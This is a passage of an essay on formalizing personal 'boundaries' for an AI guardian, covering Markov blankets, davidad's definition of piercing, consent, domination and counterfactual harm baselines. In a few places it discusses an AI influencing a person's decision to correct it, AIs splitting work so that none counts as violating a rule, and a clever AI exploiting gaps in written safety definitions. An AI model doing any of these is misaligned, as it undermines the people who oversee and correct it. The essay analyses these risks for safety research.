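John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied in a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* that the objection applies only to blankets made of fixed variables. The general definition needs only a quantity that makes the inside and the outside independent. The temperature and lighting of the grasshopper's surface could be such a quantity, even though the surface moves. Wentworth said that moving things are tricky to handle and did not claim to have a full answer.

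Demski accepted the reply and withdrew his conclusion, but he pointed out the reply's drawbacks. In a causal model, arrows between variables distinguish inputs from outputs, but a quantity calculated from many variables at once may have no clear place among the arrows. Also, a person can know that the temperature and lighting of the grasshopper's surface form a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

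Critch's definition avoids the original objection, because V, A, P and E are functions of the complete state of the world and can refer to different places in different states. The drawbacks Demski described remain. Critch's definition needs the arrows, since it consists largely of requirements that certain arrows be absent. The right division is also harder to find, because there are far more functions of the world's state than sets of regions.

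Garrabrant agreed with most of Critch's construction and praised its treatment of direction, but he objected to the clean split between A and P. A woman's skin temperature depends on both the weather and her blood flow, so it belongs naturally to both parts. He suggested defining A as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and P as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment, and letting the two overlap. Critch answered that one could assign every fine detail of the boundary to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant agreed that this would produce a clean split but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

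Garrabrant also objected to picturing a system as something that persists along a single line of time. He thinks time is itself mostly a matter of one thing screening off another, as the present screens off the past from the future in a Markov chain. A theory of boundaries that takes time for granted may therefore assume part of what it should explain. He admitted that he mostly did not know how to make the changes he wanted.

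### Boundaries in models and in the world

A similar boundary appears in active inference, Karl Friston's well-known theory in neuroscience. The theory separates an organism from its environment by a Markov blanket with sensory and active parts, and describes living things as perceiving and acting to keep their sensations close to what they expect. Critch noticed the resemblance after he had drafted his definitions. He thinks it is a mistake to assume organisms minimise surprise, partly because many settle for what is good enough. But some criticism of Friston's blankets also applies to Critch's.

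In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model that helps its user make predictions. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, like a cell membrane. They argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, and that identifying real boundaries requires further assumptions.

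Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex, in which a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, spinal neurons fire and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also send a command to the same neurons. In Pearl's definition, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. If the command is the inside, the neurons are its effect, and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer is therefore part of the patient's blanket, although nobody would call it part of the patient. The same problem arises if the neurons are the inside, because somebody else could push the leg, and the push would then belong to the blanket.

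Critch's construction handles the hammer better because he assigns everything to V, A, P or E before asking what affects what, and the hammer is plainly in E. But the tap is infiltration only if one assigns the sensors that detect stretching in the thigh muscle to V. If one assigns them to P, the tap is a perception, and the kick follows the patient's own decision rule.

Bruineberg and colleagues also observe that somebody must decide what is inside a blanket before the blanket can be identified. Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" of particles first picked out the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside and then traced a blanket around them, although the blanket seemed to form by itself. The procedure counted electrochemical influences between particles but ignored Newtonian forces, and Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for that choice. Which blankets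 can be identified also depends on the available data. For example, a brain scan that averages over thousands of neurons cannot reveal the edge of a single neuron.

Critch can answer that his W is the world itself, not a model of it. But a guardian will never have the complete state of the world, so it will have to calculate infiltration using a model that somebody built.

Even with complete knowledge, the definition would include too much. Physics seems to be roughly local, like a world made of small cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours. In such a world, we can draw a box with a wall two cells thick around any patch of empty air. The wall's outer layer is P, its inner layer is A, and the space inside is V. The environment touches only the outer layer and the interior touches only the inner one, so all four forbidden arrows are missing,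 and infiltration and exfiltration are exactly zero. The laws of physics also give the box a perfect decision rule. Critch leaves open which rules are allowed, and unless someone restricts them, the patch of air counts as a living system under the definition.

If a bullet flies through the box, infiltration remains zero. The bullet passes through the outer layer and then the inner layer before reaching the interior, so by the definition this counts as perception. The same would be true of a woman whose P included her whole skin. For the bullet to count as infiltration, P must contain only her senses, and someone has to specify them. So we cannot use the measure to discover which influences are perception, because the designer has already decided this by choosing P.

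### Finding the boundaries that matter

To respect people's boundaries, an AI has to pick them out from this enormous number of candidates. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests it might do so by causal discovery, which means working out from observations or experiments what causes what.

The best-developed method of this kind looks for agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers were different.

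In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse starts going left. The mouse's choice counts as a decision because it changes when its consequences change.

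The procedure distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's habit of going right. The experimenter changes one variable, holds all the others fixed except a second, and records whether the second responds. Repeating this for every pair gives a map of causes. Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

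Kenton and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies all the decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent always chooses what is best for it. Another is that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. This is feasible in a software simulation. With people, a guardian would have to rearrange their lives and watch how they reacted, which would violate the boundaries it was trying to find.

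The method also starts from a list of variables and a way of measuring and setting each one. Somebody has therefore already separated the mouse's choice from the rest of the world, and the algorithm does not find where the mouse's body ends. The agents it does find may also be the wrong things to protect. An installed thermostat is not an agent under the definition, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. A profit-seeking firm would pass the test, but a person in a coma would presumably fail it, because they do not adapt to anything.

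Another line of work starts from raw measurements and looks for the blankets in them. It has to account for bodies replacing their own material. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a reply to the criticism of Friston, argues that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so organisms do not have stable Markov blankets. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, respond to this kind of objection with blankets that move. At each moment, their algorithm labels every small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change over time, but an element cannot go from inside to outside without first being part of the boundary. When a flame travels along a fuse, for example, the boundary is the point between the burnt and unburnt parts, and it moves although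 the fuse does not.

In simple numerical experiments, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and Newton's cradle (a desk toy with a row of swinging balls). This is good evidence that a blanket can follow a moving thing, although these systems are far simpler than a person in a city. Beck and Ramstead also confirm that every element has a blanket at every moment, merely because of how the elements are connected, and that moving blankets add a great many more. Finding blankets is NP-hard even when they stay still, which means no known method can do it quickly in every large case. The algorithm gets around this by favouring the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

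Simplicity is a sensible criterion for a physicist, but it does not select what deserves protection, and a candle flame may meet it as easily as a child. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) notes the same limitation in product design, where the algorithm finds the blanket best supported by the data, without guidance on what that blanket should mean or do, while a designer wants the surface that makes a cup work.

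Other recent work also relies on a criterion that has to be supplied. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats identifying an agent as an optimisation problem. It selects the boundary with the lowest physical cost among those that preserve the system's internal information processing and let outside influence enter only through the boundary variables. The choice is meant to serve the system's "operational goals", so it requires knowing those goals. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (October 2026) measures influence in both directions by intervening, which would expose the two-headed coin, but it leaves the experimenter to choose the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon.

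Detection may therefore reduce the number of boundaries a guardian has to consider, but someone must still decide which ones count. A man with cancer has a boundary, and so does each cell of the tumour, which takes in nutrients, responds to its surroundings and maintains itself. A guardian that protected every boundary it found would have to defend the tumour against the surgeon. Its designers would want it to protect the man, but infiltration cannot be their reason for preferring him, because they can calculate it for the tumour too.

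Suppose the designers settle this, and the guardian can measure each person's infiltration exactly. The measurement gives a level in a distribution of histories, but it doesn't distinguish between causes, because E includes viruses, burglars and the guardian itself. An infiltration of 0.05 bits could come from a virus or from the guardian. A minimising guardian can use this figure directly, because its task is to lower the level whatever the cause. An abstaining guardian needs to know its own share, which it can work out only by comparing this course of events with one in which it behaved differently.

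## When a crossing is a violation

A rule for whether a guardian may take a particular action needs an account of causation and consent as well as a measure of infiltration. The measure does not identify who caused an influence, and it can be high even when the person consented, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient who asked for the operation.

davidad attempted the first in January 2024, in a discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), which suggests that keeping agents' boundaries intact might capture a good part of what it means for them to be safe. A reader asked what counts as "piercing" a boundary and listed seven awkward cases. davidad replied with a definition and a verdict on each case. He treats piercing a boundary and violating it as the same thing.

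### davidad's definition of piercing

For davidad, a boundary is a way of dividing up a causal model, not a region of space. The model is an abstraction, or simplified version, of a much more detailed model of the physical world. For the woman reading by a lamp, the detailed model might track every molecule in the room, while the abstraction contains only Critch's four parts, without the forbidden arrows.

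To pierce her boundary is to make this abstraction predict worse, relative to the best model that has the same four parts but lets influences cross the boundary in any way. The causing is counterfactual, so the predictions must be worse than they would have been if the agent had acted differently. Let err(a) be the abstraction's prediction error when the AI takes action a, and err*(a) the error of the best permissive model. The excess error is

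D(a) = err(a) − err*(a)

and the action pierces the boundary if D(a) > D(a₀), where a₀ is what the AI would otherwise have done.

The subtraction removes unpredictability that has nothing to do with the boundary. If a letter leaves the woman undecided for a week, both models predict her less well, and the difference between them hardly changes. But if somebody pumps an odourless gas into the room, the permissive model can use the gas to predict that she will faint, and the abstraction can't. The difference grows, so whoever pumped in the gas has pierced her boundary.

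The creature that copies a coin with probability q, and otherwise copies what it perceives, shows how excess error differs from infiltration. Suppose the designers fitted the abstraction when q was 0.1, so it predicts that the creature's inside will match its perception 95% of the time. The excess error is then 0.05 bits, the same as the infiltration. If an AI raises q to 0.5, the old abstraction's excess error rises to 0.64 bits. If the AI instead makes the creature always copy a two-headed coin, infiltration falls to zero, but the excess error rises to about 2.2 bits because the old abstraction still predicts that the creature will follow its perceptions.

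davidad's definition can therefore catch a kind of control that Critch's measure misses, as long as the designers keep the old abstraction. If they refit it after every change, the advantage disappears. davidad does not say which he intends, though one of his verdicts appeals to what people can typically do, which suggests a model fixed in advance. In that case the definition contains two points of comparison. One is the alternative action a₀, and the other is the ordinary life from which the designers built the abstraction.

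### The seven cases

| What A does to B | Does A pierce B's boundary? |
|---|---|
| Speaks and distracts B, without touching B | Probably not |
| Destroys all B's sources of food | Almost surely not |
| Has a cure while B is dying, and keeps it | Definitely not |
| Encloses B's house in concrete with B inside | Probably |
| Gives B food that B would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offers a bad trade, knowing B will accept because of an advertisement B has just seen | Definitely not |
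| Shows B the advertisement | Maybe |

davidad sees no basic difference between sound, including speech, and touch. He judges both by whether the influence takes the usual route through the senses. In his view, a sound pierces the boundary if it causes damage or goes beyond the range of conditions the boundary normally copes with. The post focuses less on whether a sound violates a boundary than on who should do something about the distraction. It argues that distracted people should usually learn to concentrate, since anyone could exploit a rule that let people announce their own boundaries, but that society rightly blames a person who blows an air horn in someone's ear.

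davidad accepts giving B free food as long as B has the usual amount of control over whether to take it. Slipping vitamins into B's drinking water would presumably fail this test, even if the vitamins were good for B.

The verdicts on destroyed food and on concrete are hard to reconcile. davidad thinks the concrete probably pierces the boundary because people can typically walk to the nearby streets, and the abstraction includes that ability. But people can also typically walk to a shop for food. davidad may see no piercing in the food case because a model that registers that nothing has entered B's mouth can predict that B will starve, but a model that registers B's hands touching concrete can equally predict that B will stay at home. The two cases differ only if the designers include freedom of movement in the abstraction and leave out access to food. The post's author suggested that the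 boundary might extend to property, which would protect the food, but a commenter pointed out that most people's food belongs to a farmer until they buy it.

davidad excuses the bad trade because A merely exploits a tendency that A did not corrupt. This makes it easy to divide the work. One AI could show the advertisement and another offer the trade, and the second would be in the clear however closely it watched the first.

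davidad calls the advertisement itself a weak point of the whole concept. If the abstraction already describes how that kind of advertising affects people, using it is not a violation, and only an unprecedented stimulus would be. He thinks existing advertising is already pretty bad, so it sets a low standard for an AI. He wants additional criteria against psychological harm and superhuman persuasion. One candidate is the filter that would reject any action containing a meaningful message. A commenter thought such a ban was politically hopeless, because companies and countries already use AI to influence people and profit from it. Another candidate is the writer Mariven's criterion for deception, which requires a model of what people believe. davidad doubts that beliefs about the world are a fully accurate description of what goes on in people's heads, and he asked for more work and different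 approaches.

Critch has proposed protecting one especially important decision, a person's choice about whether to correct an AI. In a passage reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he writes that the AI must not interfere "too much" with the person's thinking about this choice, and he describes this as respecting a boundary around the person's ability to decide independently. But an AI that explains why it should stay switched on affects that thinking through ordinary speech, as does a colleague who argues the opposite. "Too much" therefore has to distinguish fair argument from manipulation, and the concepts of infiltration and piercing don't provide a way to do that.

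### The withheld cure and the extra concrete

davidad's reason for excusing the person who keeps the cure is that "omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact". This is true only if the alternative action a₀ is to do nothing. Compared with handing over the cure, keeping it makes the difference between life and death.

For some illnesses, the choice of a₀ doesn't change the verdict. A tumour grows inside the patient, so an abstraction that includes her viscera can predict its course about as well as the permissive model can, and withholding the cure adds no excess error under either baseline. But a commenter asked whether davidad was sure of his answer when the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. Suppose a virus is about to enter a man's lungs, and the guardian has a drug that would stop it. The guardian may withhold the drug if a₀ is doing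 nothing, but if a₀ is handing the drug over, withholding it lets in an influence that the abstraction does not allow for, and the guardian has pierced the man's boundary.

The definition also covers only what an agent does, while davidad wants a guardian that protects people, even from pandemics. A guardian with that task fails if it withholds the drug, even though doing so is not a violation. It needs one standard for its own conduct and another for the results it must secure, and the judgment about the drug applies only to its conduct.

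The second verdict that depends on a baseline qualifies the concrete example. davidad says that if B is already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete creates no further prediction error and so no further violation. The two comparisons give different answers here, because B's boundary is in a bad state compared with typical human life, but the second layer makes it no worse than it would otherwise have been.

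This seems right for a layer that makes no difference, but applying the word "effectively" can require a prediction. Suppose the prisoner has been digging a tunnel and would have escaped in a month. The new concrete blocks the tunnel, so it does pierce his boundary, but we can only know this by predicting what would have happened over the next month without it. An AI that walled him in last year could also reinforce the wall this year without a new violation, because his imprisonment is now part of the background. If two AIs each build a complete wall around him on the same night, neither pierces his boundary, because the other's wall would have trapped him anyway. The designers could avoid this result by treating the two AIs as one agent, but they would then need a rule for which agents to count together.

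### Consent

Critch's example of a crossing without a violation involves two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open its boundary too. DNA crosses both boundaries, but Critch sees no violation because the exchange respected each organism's decision rule. He explains this without referring to what the paramecia want.

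Viruses are a good test of the idea. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* observes that a virus generally doesn't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets it in. The cell also lets in nutrients, and the paper finds no way to distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences. Critch's example suggests that the difference is whether the cell's decision rule still operates afterward. It does after the cell absorbs a nutrient, but a virus turns the cell to making more viruses. davidad's definition gives the same result if the designers built the abstraction from healthy cells, because that abstraction would predict an infected cell badly.

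Applied to people, the same test misses some violations and flags some acts that people have consented to. Suppose a robber threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his wallet. The man hears the threat through his ears, decides by his own rule to hand it over, and makes decisions the next day much as he did before. His decision rule has operated throughout, but nobody would call this consent. A patient under general anaesthetic has her decision rule stop operating for several hours while a stranger cuts her open, and she has agreed to all of it. A guardian of human beings would need a full theory of consent, and Critch did not offer the paramecia as one.

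*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* also uses surgery as an example. A patient agrees to let a surgeon remove a cancerous tumour, but an overzealous guardian stops the surgeon from cutting her skin. She could not make the guardian allow the operation without what davidad calls a "boundary protocol", a procedure by which agents can safely open their boundaries to one another. davidad attributes the idea to Critch and considers it strictly better than his own version, but he said he did not see how to work out the mathematics and hoped that Critch could.

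A protocol would have to turn a decision made inside the patient's boundary into permission for something outside it to enter. The permission needs limits, because a patient who agrees to have a tumour removed has not agreed to lose a kidney. It must remain valid while she is under anaesthetic and cannot confirm it, but she must be able to withdraw it beforehand. It must be void if somebody obtained it by threats or lies.

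Critch admires the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a guide to how a powerful non-human institution, in this case science, should treat people. The report requires that subjects receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. A guardian could check fairly easily that the patient received the information. To check that she agreed voluntarily, it would need to know which influences on her decision were fair, the same problem davidad met with advertising. Until someone solves this problem, an AI that is good at persuasion could get permission for almost any crossing.

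Even sincere consent may not settle whether a crossing is a violation. A commenter on davidad's interview asked whether euthanasia always violates a boundary if the boundary exists to keep a body alive. Under Critch's test it would, because the patient's decision rule does not continue. But a guardian that respected the patient's autonomy would have to allow euthanasia. davidad has said that he ultimately wants boundaries to formalise rules against doing harm and against disrespecting autonomy, and here the two rules conflict.

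### Harm without a crossing

Neither davidad nor the post claims that intact boundaries are enough for safety. Both concede cancer most readily as an exception, since it arises inside the boundary. Other things harm a person from outside without ever touching them.

One commenter imagines Steve and his enemy Bob, who knew Steve well before anyone built a guardian. Bob uses an AI to create minds of a kind Steve would care about, makes them suffer, and never tells Steve. Nothing inside Steve changes, so no model predicts him less accurately, and Bob has used only his own memories. If the guardian protects those minds too, it can stop Bob for their sake, but it still has no reason to think he has wronged Steve. Another commenter mentions a more ordinary case, harming someone by isolating them.

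The post's author answered that emotional harm depends on how people interpret what happens to them, and that people can in principle change their interpretations. This might help with distress, but Steve feels none, because he doesn't know. Another answer is to extend people's boundaries to cover what they care about, or to give families and friendships their own boundaries. But the guardian would then have to know what Steve cares about to know how far his boundary extends, and Critch introduced boundaries partly to avoid having to infer such things. The extended boundaries would also overlap. If two brothers both care about the family home and one wants to sell it, he cannot do so without crossing the other's boundary.

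A sceptical reader turned this into a general dilemma. Any definition of a boundary, the reader argued, will either leave easy ways to torture or destroy a person without piercing it, or cover so much that people must pierce one another's boundaries all the time. In the second case, implied consent alone would determine which crossings were violations. Another commenter correctly replied that nobody had proved this for every possible definition, but the cases so far fit the pattern quite well.

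The commenter who invented Steve also argues that closing the known gaps in the definition may not help him, because a clever AI that wants to hurt him will find gaps no human has thought of. Steve would be safer if nobody built an AI that wanted to hurt him, and the commenter suggests giving each person real influence over which preferences about that person an AI adopts. The objection is strongest against a guardian that has to hold off a hostile superintelligence by enforcing a written definition. A guardian that doesn't want to hurt anyone has less reason to search for gaps, although it could still find them by accident while pursuing some other goal.

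### Clauses for air, water and food

davidad deals with the destroyed food supply by adding to the mandate. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) he proposed to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water". In his reply about the seven cases he included food and a breathable atmosphere, and he said that a safety plan would need such goals alongside the prohibitions.

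These clauses also help with harms that are too small to count individually. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes a billion AIs that each release a little toxic gas. No single AI makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but together they make the planet uninhabitable. Limits on each AI's impact do not prevent this. If a million AIs each stayed just within the limit of 10⁻⁴ in Dalrymple's sample specification, we should still expect about a hundred of them to harm somebody. A clause that sets a standard for the air itself applies no matter who polluted it.

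But someone has to choose the standard. A commenter on davidad's interview asked how much of a toxin a person may give to others before it becomes a violation, and noted that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. The designers must also decide which goods belong on the list. A diabetic needs insulin as much as water, so a guardian that supplies water but not insulin reflects somebody's judgement about what people are owed. The list can be much shorter than a complete theory of well-being, but it is now a list of goods people are owed rather than a list of boundaries.

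davidad accepts this because he wants the mandate only as a stopgap. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread, report that he compares the task to protecting someone's hearing, which requires no understanding of music as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. He was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution arrived. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

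The comparison with hearing works well for violence, where a crude limit prevents most of the damage, but it is less convincing for persuasion. A loud noise is dangerous whatever it means, but a manipulative message does harm through its meaning, which a decibel meter cannot detect. The length of time also matters, because people can live for a few weeks without a new drug or a fair rule about advertising, but over decades these omissions would shape their lives. When davidad endorsed *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023), a summary of his approach, he called it a picture of his "current best hope" and said he would welcome something better.

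### Power that the guardian never uses

An AI guardian could respect every boundary and still have the power to interfere with anyone as it pleased. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because he can do as he likes only while his master's goodwill lasts. Pettit therefore rejects the definition of freedom as the absence of interference. On his view, people are free when nobody dominates them, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, without having to answer to them.

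None of the tests for a violation can detect domination. An unused power sends no influence into anyone's body, so infiltration is zero and every model predicts as well as before. People who know about the power may start to flatter the guardian's operators and avoid subjects that might annoy them, but they do so by their own decision rules, based on what they have seen and heard. davidad's night watchman has this power by design, since it must be able to overcome any attacker.

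Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends mainly on how probable interference is. They think a slave whose master is certain never to interfere has lost much less than Pettit supposes, and that most real slaves are unfree because their masters probably will interfere. This view is encouraging for davidad, whose plan depends on proving that the AI will stay within its requirements. But the proof would cover only the requirements in force, and whoever can rewrite them would still have the master's power to interfere.

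Pettit does not demand that all such power disappear. A state can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they control how it does so and can contest its decisions. The time limit in davidad's plan and the stakeholders' vote before deployment would provide some of this control, but a person whom no stakeholder represents would gain none. The post on agent safety also proposes using technology to help people strengthen and defend their own boundaries. That would reduce their dependence on a guardian's restraint, but probably not by much if the guardian is far more capable than they are.

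## Why "not intervening" needs a point of comparison

A guardian's restraint has so far meant that it does not itself cause violations. davidad measures causing against whatever the AI would otherwise have done, and Dalrymple's sample specification measures it against a null action, but neither gives a way to find that alternative. This may look like a detail that engineers can settle later. The following argument suggests that it is part of the rule:

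1. To say that an AI intervened is to say that it made a difference.
2. A difference is always a difference from some alternative.
3. For a system that is already running, several alternatives have an equal claim to the name "doing nothing".
4. These alternatives give different verdicts on the same action.

A rule against intervening is therefore incomplete until someone chooses an alternative, and the choice needs reasons that the rule does not supply.

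Even when an AI's intervention seems to make no difference to the outcome, identifying its effect still requires a comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone near two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell the camps apart, and it bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, yet the drone plainly harmed them. The remedy, which comes from the theory of causation, is to compare the bombing with an alternative in which some of the actual facts are held fixed. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, so we keep that fact and ask what would have happened if the drone had not dropped its bomb. The refugees would have lived.

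### The floodgate

Suppose a guardian controls a floodgate on a river. It has kept the gate shut for ten years, and in that time people have built 100 houses on the dry land downstream. After heavy rain, the water behind the gate is rising. Keeping the gate shut will flood 10 houses upstream, while opening it will flood the 100 houses downstream. Everyone has left, so only the houses are at stake.

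The guardian has an abstaining mandate, which forbids it to violate boundaries itself, and a flooded house counts as a violation. Here, an action wrongs a household if the household's home floods under that action but would have stayed dry under the baseline.

| Baseline | Households wronged by holding | Households wronged by opening |
|---|---|---|
| No command: the gate stays shut | 0 | 100 |
| Power off: a spring opens the gate | 10 | 0 |
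| Yesterday's state: every house is dry | 10 | 100 |
| The gate was never built | 10 | 100, but the lower houses would not exist |

If doing nothing means sending no command, the guardian must hold the gate. If it means switching off, the guardian must open it.

If the baseline is yesterday's state, both actions wrong somebody, so a strict rule of abstaining leaves the guardian with no permitted action. Its designers could tell it to choose the action that wrongs fewer people. But the guardian would then be choosing which innocent people to flood, as a minimising guardian does, and the abstaining mandate was supposed to prevent that.

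The baseline without a gate gives the same counts, though the figure of 100 is less certain. The river would have run freely and left the upper houses dry. Nobody would have built on the land below, so the 100 households would presumably be living somewhere else, also dry. Compared with that, opening the gate makes all of them worse off tonight. We can't make the same comparison for their houses, which wouldn't exist. If we also count the ten years the households have already spent on pleasant riverside land, some may be no worse off overall than if they had never moved there.

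The water, the houses and the guardian's options are the same in every row. Even a guardian that knew every physical fact about the river and could measure every household's infiltration in bits would not know which row to use.

### Two groups of flooded owners in Houston

Something close to this happened in 2017, when Hurricane Harvey reached Houston. The US Army Corps of Engineers runs two dams there, Barker and Addicks, with gated outlets. According to Justia's *Milton v. United States* (2022), the Corps' manual requires it to close the gates if an inch of rain falls within 24 hours or if it expects flooding downstream. The Corps closed them on 25 August, and more than 30 inches of rain fell on the city in four days. It then released water, and some properties below the dams flooded. Properties above the dams flooded too. According to *Ablan v. United States* (2025), their owners alleged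 that the Corps' protocol was to use all available storage to protect downtown Houston, even if this flooded private land.

Both groups sued under the rule that the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. In the downstream case, according to Marzulla's *Court of Federal Claims Finds Takings Liability for Downstream Flooding*, the government wanted to compare the flood with a world without the dams. It argued that the flooding might have been as bad or worse in that world, so the Corps could not have caused it. The court instead asked what would have happened if the Corps had not made the releases, and found the government liable. The same court had already found the government liable to the upstream owners for, in effect, taking a permanent right to flood their land.

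The government therefore had to answer both for keeping the water in and for letting it out. A court can consistently award money for both afterwards, because the government can pay both groups. But a rule that tells a guardian what to do at the time is useless if it forbids both actions.

Other American flood cases have used different baselines. After Hurricane Katrina, property owners near New Orleans blamed a shipping channel that the Corps had built. Liskow's *Federal Circuit Holds U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Not Liable* explains that the owners lost partly because they had not compared the damage with what would have happened without any government action. In a 2023 case about recurring floods, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued for a third baseline. If the government had improved land and later took a harmful action that it had not planned when it made the improvement, the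 Chamber wanted courts to use the period just before the harmful action as the baseline. The Chamber, which had supported the owners, reports that the court agreed with its approach. Together, these cases roughly match three of the four rows in the table.

### Harm measured against a default action

A formal definition of harm might be expected to fix the baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. They then replace "not performed it" with a default action, written ā. If the agent takes action a and the result is y, the harm in its simplest form is

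h(a, y) = E[ max{ 0, U(ā, Y_ā) − U(a, y) } ]

U is the person's utility, and Y_ā is the result the default action would have produced in the same circumstances. E averages over whatever remains unknown once we have seen what happened. Because of the maximum, only cases in which the default would have been better count as harm, so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another.

In the paper's main example, a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are equal, but doctors prefer treatment 1, and the paper's definition of harm explains why. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in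 every 100, and 10 of those would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

If we change the default, the figures change. The table gives the number of patients harmed per 100, assuming that deaths from treatment 2 are unrelated to how the same patients would have fared otherwise.

| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no treatment | 0 | 30 |
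| Gives treatment 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives treatment 2 | 10 | 16 |

A doctor who walks away harms nobody by the first standard and 30 patients in 100 by the second. Richens and colleagues accept this and give reasons for using each standard. If a bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, the default is no treatment, so he has only failed to help. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, that treatment is the default, so her neglect is harmful. They apply the same reasoning to a stock example about golf clubs. Alice does not harm Bob by deciding not to give him her clubs, but she does harm him if she is a shop clerk and he has paid for the clubs, even though in both cases she keeps them and he goes without.

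They conclude that no single default suits every situation, so the person using the definition has to choose one. This is reasonable for a measuring tool, since someone running a drug trial also has to decide whether to compare the drug with a placebo or another drug. But it means that a designer who uses the definition to complete a rule against intervening must supply the point of comparison the rule lacked. Later work still requires this choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision "with respect to a baseline" decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for pairs of actions. Under this definition, an action that does better than another on average still harms any individual who would have done better under the other, and the designer has to specify the action used for comparison.

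Beckers and colleagues object that this definition never counts the default action as harmful, just as Dalrymple's sample specification always permits the null action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and her patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than his original illness. The drug has surely harmed him, but if following the guidelines is the default, the drug does no harm under this definition. Richens and colleagues discuss nearly the same case and say the default there should be no treatment, because the question is about what the drug itself does. That default gives the right answer, but only because we chose it already knowing which answer we wanted, and we don't know that in the floodgate case.

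### Harm measured against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, a level of well-being d on a scale from 0 to 1. On their definition, an action harms a person if two things are true:

- the outcome leaves the person below d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left the person worse off.

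Their simplest example is a diner who considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is the waiter's utility with a tip, so the diner has harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is his utility without one, so there is no harm, even if the causes and utilities are the same as in the United States. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), calculates the amount of harm. A tip of x dollars is worth x/100 to the waiter, and 20% is customary, so on a $100 bill the default, d, is 0.2. The harm is either d or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower, minus the waiter's actual utility. If the diner could have given at most $5 and gives $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, but there would be no harm if d were 0.

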